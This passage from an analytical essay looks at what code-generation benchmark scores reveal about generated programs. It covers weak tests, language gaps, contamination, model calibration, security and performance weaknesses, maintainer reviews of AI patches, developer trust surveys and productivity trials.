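| 60% | 60% | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| 65% | 60% | 67.5% | 66.8% |
| 60% | 65% | 62.8% | 71.0% |

In the first row, the tests create a gap of 4 points where none exists. In the second, they hide almost all of C++'s 5-point lead. In the third, they widen Python's lead from 5 points to 8. Equal false-acceptance rates also change a gap, but only by shrinking it. With a rate of 10% in both languages, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4.5.

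Fu and colleagues' results also show how the gaps changed in their own data, but one column of their table needs reinterpreting. They call a program correct if it passes every test in three sets combined. Each set should therefore accept 100% of correct programs, but the table gives 86% for C and C++ and 91% for Python 3 with the CodeContests tests. These numbers make sense if they are the share of accepted programs that are correct. In that case, the results for all three sets imply that 46% of DeepSeek-R1's programs in C and C++ were correct, and 74% of those in Python.

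These are the resulting rates for each model, calculated from the published table:

| Model | C and C++: correct | C and C++: accepted | Python 3: correct | Python 3: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 52% | 74% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 40% | 64% | 69% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's output | 8% | 10% | 52% | 59% |

For the first two models, weak tests hardly changed the gap. The tests missed a larger share of the wrong programs in Python, but fewer Python programs were wrong, so both rates rose by about the same amount. For the small Qwen model, the gap grew from 44 to 49 points.

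The gaps are surprisingly large, but the prompt shown in the paper asks for a Python program, which may have contributed to the low rates in C and C++. The definition of "correct" is also imperfect, since a wrong program can pass all three test sets and a single faulty test can fail a correct one.

Fu and colleagues' study doesn't cover Java or Rust, and the audit of AtCoder covers only C++. To measure the effect on a comparison like Multi-LCB, researchers would need to run the accepted programs in each language on a second, independent set of tests.

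### LeetCode's tests and the Copilot results

Siroš and colleagues relied entirely on LeetCode's hidden tests to decide whether Copilot's programs were correct. They acknowledge that the tests may not be comprehensive, but assume that LeetCode is highly unlikely to accept a wrong program because so many people use the site and it keeps evolving.

Siroš and colleagues relied only on LeetCode's tests to check the accepted programs. The site's popularity is a reasonable argument for trusting those tests, since users who notice a missing test can report it. But AtCoder is also large and well run, and at least 4.4% of the accepted programs in Xie and colleagues' sample were wrong. LeetCode's tests could be better or worse than AtCoder's.

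The correction formula shows which of their results depend on the assumption. When missing outputs are counted as failures, Copilot's first suggestion solved 59.8% of the problems in Java and 40.6% in Python. For the true rates to be equal, LeetCode would have had to accept about a third of the wrong Java programs and none of the wrong Python ones, which is very unlikely. Among problems for which Copilot produced a program, Java led by only 4.5 points. A false-acceptance rate of 10% in Java and zero in Python would explain that lead.

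The any-suggestion rate is more exposed to weak tests, because every wrong suggestion is another chance of a false acceptance. If LeetCode accepted 2% of wrong programs and the errors were independent, a problem for which all of Copilot's suggestions were wrong would have an 18% chance of at least one acceptance with ten suggestions and 11% with six. Copilot offered about nine or ten suggestions per problem in Java and between five and six in Python, so false acceptances would have raised Java's rate more. The real effect is probably smaller, since Copilot's suggestions for one problem are often similar and would tend to pass or fail together.

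### Testing models on new problems

Better tests can't correct for contamination, because a remembered solution is usually a correct one. LiveCodeBench records when each contest problem appeared, so researchers can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Xie and colleagues used the same method for their Codeforces problems. The model they tested had a declared cut-off of January 2026, and their earliest problem dates from March 8.

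The method depends on knowing the cut-off, which developers often give only approximately. Multi-LCB lists at least one impossible cut-off date. Ivanova and colleagues point out that new problems can also resemble old ones closely enough for a remembered solution to help.

Even recent problems can end up in the training data of later models. Multi-LCB's newest problems date from February to May 2025, after most of the models in the study were trained, but developers of models released in late 2026 could easily have trained on them.

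Filtering by date also leaves fewer problems. Multi-LCB has 1,055 problems but only about 131 in its newest group, and Xie and colleagues had 41. With 41 problems, the 95% interval around a rate of 50% extends about 15 points either way.

Ivanova and colleagues plotted the models' success rates by the month the problems appeared. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models' rates fell from about 80% to 60%. In the main text, they attribute the higher rates on older problems to exposure during training and describe sudden drops at the models' cut-off dates. In an appendix, they give a second possible cause, that the problems became harder over time.

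A falling curve can't separate these explanations, but a comparison of models with different cut-offs can. In this invented example, model A's training data ends in June 2024 and model B's in December 2024:

| | Problems from early 2024 | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 65% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 60% |

The two models score the same as each other on problems from early 2024, which both could have seen, and on problems from early 2025, which neither could have seen. On problems from late 2024, which only model B could have seen, model B leads by 10 points, which is evidence of contamination. The total fall of 20 points from early 2024 to early 2025 could come from either cause or both, because the later problems are also ones the models could not have seen.

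Ivanova and colleagues show monthly trends for their ten best models, averaged over all the languages, but they don't compare the sudden drops they describe with each model's training cut-off. If each model's score dropped at its own cut-off, that would be good evidence that the models remembered older problems. If all the scores dropped in the same month, harder problems would be the better explanation.

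### Does contamination differ by language?

The Multi-LCB paper lists "language-specific contamination" among its findings in the abstract and says in the introduction that evidence of leaked problems varies by language. But in the appendix with the monthly curves, it describes the same decline in every language and concludes that the cause is not specific to any of them.

The paper's tables allow a rough check. These are the mean pass@1 rates of the fifteen models with results for both the full set and the newest problems, again leaving out the two Nemotron models:

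| | Python | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,055 problems | 56.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 41.1% |
| Problems from February to May 2025 | 42.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 30.8% |
| Fall in points | 14.0 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Fall as a share of the first rate | 25% | 22% | 23% | 25% |

Relative to their starting values, the rates fell equally in Python and Rust. In percentage points, they fell most in Python and least in Rust, which on its own would fit the idea that models remember more Python solutions. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the strongest model in the group, the rates fell by nearly the same number of percentage points in all four languages, between 10.8 and 12.0.

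So the tables give little support to the claim that contamination differs by language. They don't disprove it, because harder problems may also lower the rates by different amounts in different languages. Repeating the test with models A and B in each language could settle the question.

Memorization may also carry over between languages, because a model that has memorized a Java solution may be able to write the same method in Python. In that case, contamination would raise scores in every language, including those with few published solutions.

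### Links to LeetCode in Copilot's programs

Siroš and colleagues found a direct sign of memorization. For five of their 1,760 problems, Copilot's output included links to LeetCode, although the problem descriptions it received contained none. The links did not work, and they appeared only in Python.

In the printed example, the task is to decide whether a list can be split into runs of consecutive numbers. Copilot's Python suggestion starts with comments about a greedy method and its running time, then gives the same few links to a LeetCode discussion over and over. The address contains the problem's full name and the title of the discussion, which is about a Java solution.

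Copilot's training data evidently included pages about this problem, but the links don't show that it had memorized a working program. Siroš and colleagues say that how often Copilot repeats known solutions needs further study. The five cases also don't show that memorization mattered more in Python, because Copilot could have reproduced a known solution in Java or C++ without printing a link. If memorization did help most in Python, it didn't raise Python's rate above Java's.

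Döderlein and colleagues' test of Codex without the problem descriptions is better evidence because it covered several languages. Function names and input types are sometimes enough to guess an easy task, so not all of Codex's success came from memory. But its success rates in Python, Java and C++ were within 5 percentage points of each other, and Python's was the lowest, so there is no sign that memory gave Python an advantage.

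A more direct test would change a known problem so that the remembered solution fails. The height problem, for example, could ask how many pupils are out of place in a line that should run from tallest to shortest. For the heights 1, 3, 2, the answer changes from 2 to 3, but the remembered program still prints 2. The new version is no harder, so a lower success rate would suggest that the model had remembered the original solution. If the rate fell by 20 percentage points in Python and by 5 in Rust, memory could account for up to 15 points of any lead Python had over Rust on the original problems.

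## What a correctness rate tells someone deciding whether to trust generated code

Before anyone has looked at a generated program, the correctness rate gives a developer the odds that it is correct. Running the program, reading it or knowing how hard the problem is can change those odds a great deal.

### From a rate to one program

In the LeetCode tests of Copilot, about 60% of first suggestions in Java and 45% of those in Rust were correct, excluding problems for which Copilot produced nothing. Suppose someone runs one of these programs on the examples printed in the problem. The calculation below assumes that the examples catch 80% of wrong programs and that every correct program passes them.

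Out of 100 Java programs, 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. All 60 correct programs pass the examples, and so do 8 of the wrong ones, so a Java program that passes has a 60 / 68 = 88% chance of being correct. Out of 100 Rust programs, 45 correct ones and 11 wrong ones pass, which gives 45 / 56 = 80%. The gap between the languages is 15 points among all programs but 8 points among those that pass.

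If p is the correctness rate and d is the share of wrong programs that the check catches, the probability that a passing program is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Wrong programs caught | Java | Rust | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 13 |
| 80% | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| 95% | 97% | 94% | 3 |

The gap shrinks because both rates are already fairly high. A check that catches 80% of wrong programs multiplies the odds of correctness by five in any language. The same check would raise rates of 5% and 1% to 21% and 5%, widening the gap from 4 percentage points to 16.

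A check may also catch more mistakes in one language than in another. Suppose half of the wrong Rust programs don't compile, and the examples catch 80% of the rest. Together they catch 90% of the wrong programs. A Rust program that passes both checks is then correct with probability 0.45 / 0.505 = 89%, slightly better than Java's 88%, although Rust's correctness rate was 15 points lower before the checks.

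These probabilities are averages over easy and hard problems. On hard problems in Rust, only 15% of Copilot's first suggestions were correct, so a suggestion that passes the examples has a 47% chance of being correct instead of 80%. The chance also depends on the type of mistake, since the examples can miss some entirely, as the printed example in the summing problem never reveals the overflow.

In the Java calculation, 12% of the programs that pass are wrong. Xie and colleagues found a similar share, at least 11%, for AI-written Codeforces programs. This similarity doesn't confirm the 80%, because the share of wrong programs left after a check also depends on how many programs were wrong before it.

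### Can a model's confidence single out the wrong programs?

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a user can also ask it how sure it is that a program is correct. If these estimates were reliable, a developer could accept the programs the model rated highly and spend their time checking the rest.

Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes two common measures. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

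Good calibration alone doesn't help anyone choose between programs. In this invented example, two models each write 100 programs, of which 60 are correct:

| | Stated confidence | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% for all 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 90% for 60 programs, 15% for 40 | 54 of 60, 6 of 40 | 0.105 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only model B's confidence helps a user decide which programs to check. The Brier skill score measures how much a model's confidence improves on predicting the overall pass rate for every program. It is 0 for model A and 1 − 0.105/0.240 = 0.56 for model B.

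Real models have been much closer to model A. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested confidence measures based on token probabilities, then adjusted them to match the observed results. For the open model CodeLlama on MBPP+, a version of the MBPP exercises with more tests, the adjustment improved the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But the skill score was about 0.001, so the adjusted confidence was hardly more informative than the pass rate. The best skill score on MBPP+ was 0.041, and on a second benchmark, BigCodeBench, the scores were near zero for every model.

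An earlier study, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024), found that when models completed single lines of code, their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.15). One confidence measure, based on the probability of the whole output, did slightly worse than using the overall success rate as the confidence for every completion.

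Calibration may also differ by language. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and asked how confident they were in their answers. The models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, while in Python and JavaScript their confidence was closer to their accuracy or even below it. The paper doesn't discuss Java or Rust separately, and its smaller test on writing code includes Python and C++ but not Java or Rust.

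The same pattern would appear if a model gave nearly the same confidence in every language. A model that always reports 80% is overconfident by 30 points in a language where it gets half the answers right, and underconfident by 10 where it gets 90% right. The paper's correlations are also hard to interpret. They relate accuracy to the difference between two measures of confidence. The paper takes the positive correlations to mean that models overestimate more where they do better, but that interpretation contradicts its main finding.

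For now, a developer with a generated Rust program can't use the model's confidence to account for how the language affects correctness. Running the program on a few inputs with known answers is better evidence of whether it is correct.

### What an accepted verdict leaves untested

Passing every test on a contest problem provides little evidence about whether code would serve users well, resist attackers or be easy for colleagues to change later. Software written for work may need all of these qualities, but a contest program is short, and nobody needs it again after the judge has run it on some inputs.

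**Security.** Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, gave 159 developers, mostly freelancers, the same task in Python. They had to add registration, login and a list of links to a small web application, and the instructions told them to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. Of the 159 programs, 138 worked. These are the shares of working programs with each weakness:

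| Weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another website can trigger actions in a user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| The program doesn't check its input properly | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| An attacker's text can run as code in a visitor's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| An attacker's text can change a database command | 21% | 7% | 14% |

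Nearly all the working programs had at least one serious weakness, whether they were written with or without AI. Programs avoided an average of 1.8 of the five weaknesses without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini, but these differences were not statistically significant. The result is evidence that working code is often insecure, but not that Gemini made it less secure. Gemini may even have helped with password security.

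A program that passes its tests can still be slow on larger inputs. *Assessing the Performance of AI-Generated Code*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues, examined Copilot programs that had already passed their tests. One program finds the prime factors of a number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on, up to whatever remains after dividing out the factors already found. For the prime 1,000,000,007, this takes about a billion steps, while a version that stops at the square root takes about 32,000. At 100 nanoseconds per step in Python, the first version takes about 100 seconds and the second about 3 milliseconds. The benchmark's tests use numbers such as 8 and 57, for which both versions finish almost instantly.

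Li, Cheng and colleagues also scanned the accepted programs for patterns known to be slow. One tool flagged 38 pieces of code in about 94 Java programs, and another flagged 14 places in about 134 Python programs for HumanEval. A flagged pattern may not matter in practice. The two languages also had different problems and tools, so the counts don't show that Copilot's Java code was slower than its Python code.

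Code can pass a project's tests without fitting well into the project. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied patches (sets of changes) written by AI for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real Python project and the project's tests decide whether it succeeded. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 of these patches without telling them who had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

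METR adjusted that figure for how strict the reviewers were. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%, so METR counts a raw acceptance rate of 34% as 50%.

Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and the tests were too weak to catch this. The models had only one attempt, while people can usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompts could prevent many of the rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

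AI agents' fixes to real projects also go unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code, so an unmerged fix is not necessarily wrong. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes by five agents. Projects merged many, but others stayed open or were closed because of failing tests, incomplete fixes, or timing and workflow problems.

Evidence on how easy AI-assisted code is to change later is mixed. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than other code. They also cite their own earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor, which found that work sped up at first but the code grew more complex in the long run.

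A new study follows 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output of pull requests with AI. The company eventually did so, but the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but a change can stay in place for years and still contain a security hole or be hard to maintain. He et al. found no evidence of a sharp drop in quality, but say their measures could miss slower damage.

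### Do developers trust generated code too much?

Trust in a tool is warranted when it matches the tool's reliability. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) calls this calibrated trust and notes that people rely on AI more when its output takes more effort to check. This may mean that they check less often when mistakes are harder to see.

Jost and colleagues summarise several early experiments on how assistants affect code security, and the results conflict. In one, by Perry and colleagues, 47 students and professionals worked on security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, some with an assistant based on Codex. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code, and participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy its suggestions. But in a study of 58 students writing C, the group with AI help produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher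 than the group without it.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes another experiment in which developers often accepted insecure suggestions, such as the outdated hash function MD5, without checking them properly. This is clearer evidence of too much trust, because the suggestions were known to be bad.

In Jost and colleagues' experiment, one participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it. Several experienced developers said they tested or corrected what Gemini wrote. Participants who had programmed for longer tended to produce more secure code, but those with security experience did no better than those without it.

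Surveys measure what developers say about their trust, which may differ from what they do. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. These are the 14,304 answers:

| When respondents trust the output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
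| Only for low-risk tasks | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Trust in AI output may have risen since 2025, but Stack Overflow's figures can't show by how much, because its 2025 and 2026 surveys offered different answers. Stack Overflow reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, a "huge increase" from 31% in 2025. The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the four answers with some kind of trust, and most of those answers come with a condition. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, gives the 2025 result as 46% who distrusted it and 33% who trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. Someone who trusts only what they can check might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and counted towards the 87% in 2026.

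The respondents were not a random sample either. Our World in Data points out that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. The survey probably underrepresents developers who no longer visit the site because they ask an AI instead.

Respondents' use of AI fits their cautious answers. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. When they develop with AI, 67% write code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy or run live systems.

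Developers also seem to hold AI-written code to a higher standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automatic checks. They were less willing if AI had written it, even for routine work. METR's maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI, so they had no such bias, but they still rejected many that had passed the tests.

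Trusting output that is easy to verify is sensible if people verify it. In the Java calculation, running the examples raises the chance of a correct program from 60% to 88%, but the chance stays at 60% for a developer who skips this step. The survey answers don't show how often developers do this check.

### Do contest scores predict usefulness?

The best evidence that benchmark scores predict usefulness comes from an experiment with older models. For *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 people, mostly computer science students, solve as many short programming tasks as they could in 35 minutes. Some worked without AI, while others had help from one of seven models, through either editor suggestions or a chat window.

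Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average. People using the weakest models, two versions of CodeLlama 7B, were 10 seconds slower, which is no real difference. People were 64 seconds faster with the larger CodeLlama 34B, 78 seconds faster with GPT-3.5 and 60 seconds faster with GPT-4o, although only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. The models that did better on HumanEval were generally more helpful than the weakest ones.

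But the benefit did not grow in proportion to the scores. These are the comparisons between chat models:

| Comparison | Improvement on HumanEval | Reduction in time per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B over 7B | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama 34B | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that gains on benchmarks may stop bringing practical benefits after a certain point. The intervals are too wide to establish this, because the second improvement could have saved as much time as the first. The number of tasks people completed did not differ significantly between any groups, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short.

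The results for algorithmic tasks, which came from HumanEval, are the most relevant to contest problems. People with AI took 11.4% longer on these tasks, but were 26.3% faster at rearranging data and 17.1% faster at editing existing code. One reason may be that the model received the task only if the participant typed it in, whereas a benchmark gives the model the full problem statement. Explaining a short puzzle to an assistant can take about as long as solving it. Also, not all models of the time could solve the tasks, so the result may not hold for current models.

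The best-known evidence that an assistant with high scores may not make people faster is a trial with experienced programmers. In early 2025, METR let 16 open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Willison reports that the developers afterwards estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, so their own impressions were unreliable.

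That slowdown is no longer a good estimate. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less time. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

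At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and by about half after longer use. The effect was larger in newer projects (44%) than in those created before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). A contest score is a fixed measure of a model's ability, but the benefit here also depended on the user's experience and the code they were working on.

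He et al. looked for an extra gain among AI users after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and found none. This is weak evidence against the value of better models, because few developers still worked without AI by then and the comparison can't detect an improvement that reached everyone in the same month.

A contest score is a reasonable way to rule out weak models, because a model that fails most easy problems is unlikely to be much help. A trial on the buyer's own code is much more useful for choosing between two models that solve nearly all the easy problems, and it also lets reviewers judge style, security and fit.

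The evidence is weaker still for choosing between languages. None of these experiments compares the same developers working in Java and Rust, so they don't show how much of a 15-point gap on LeetCode would remain in the developers' finished work. The first calculation gives a reason to expect a smaller gap, because developers compile and test their code, but it covers only mistakes that compiling and testing can find.
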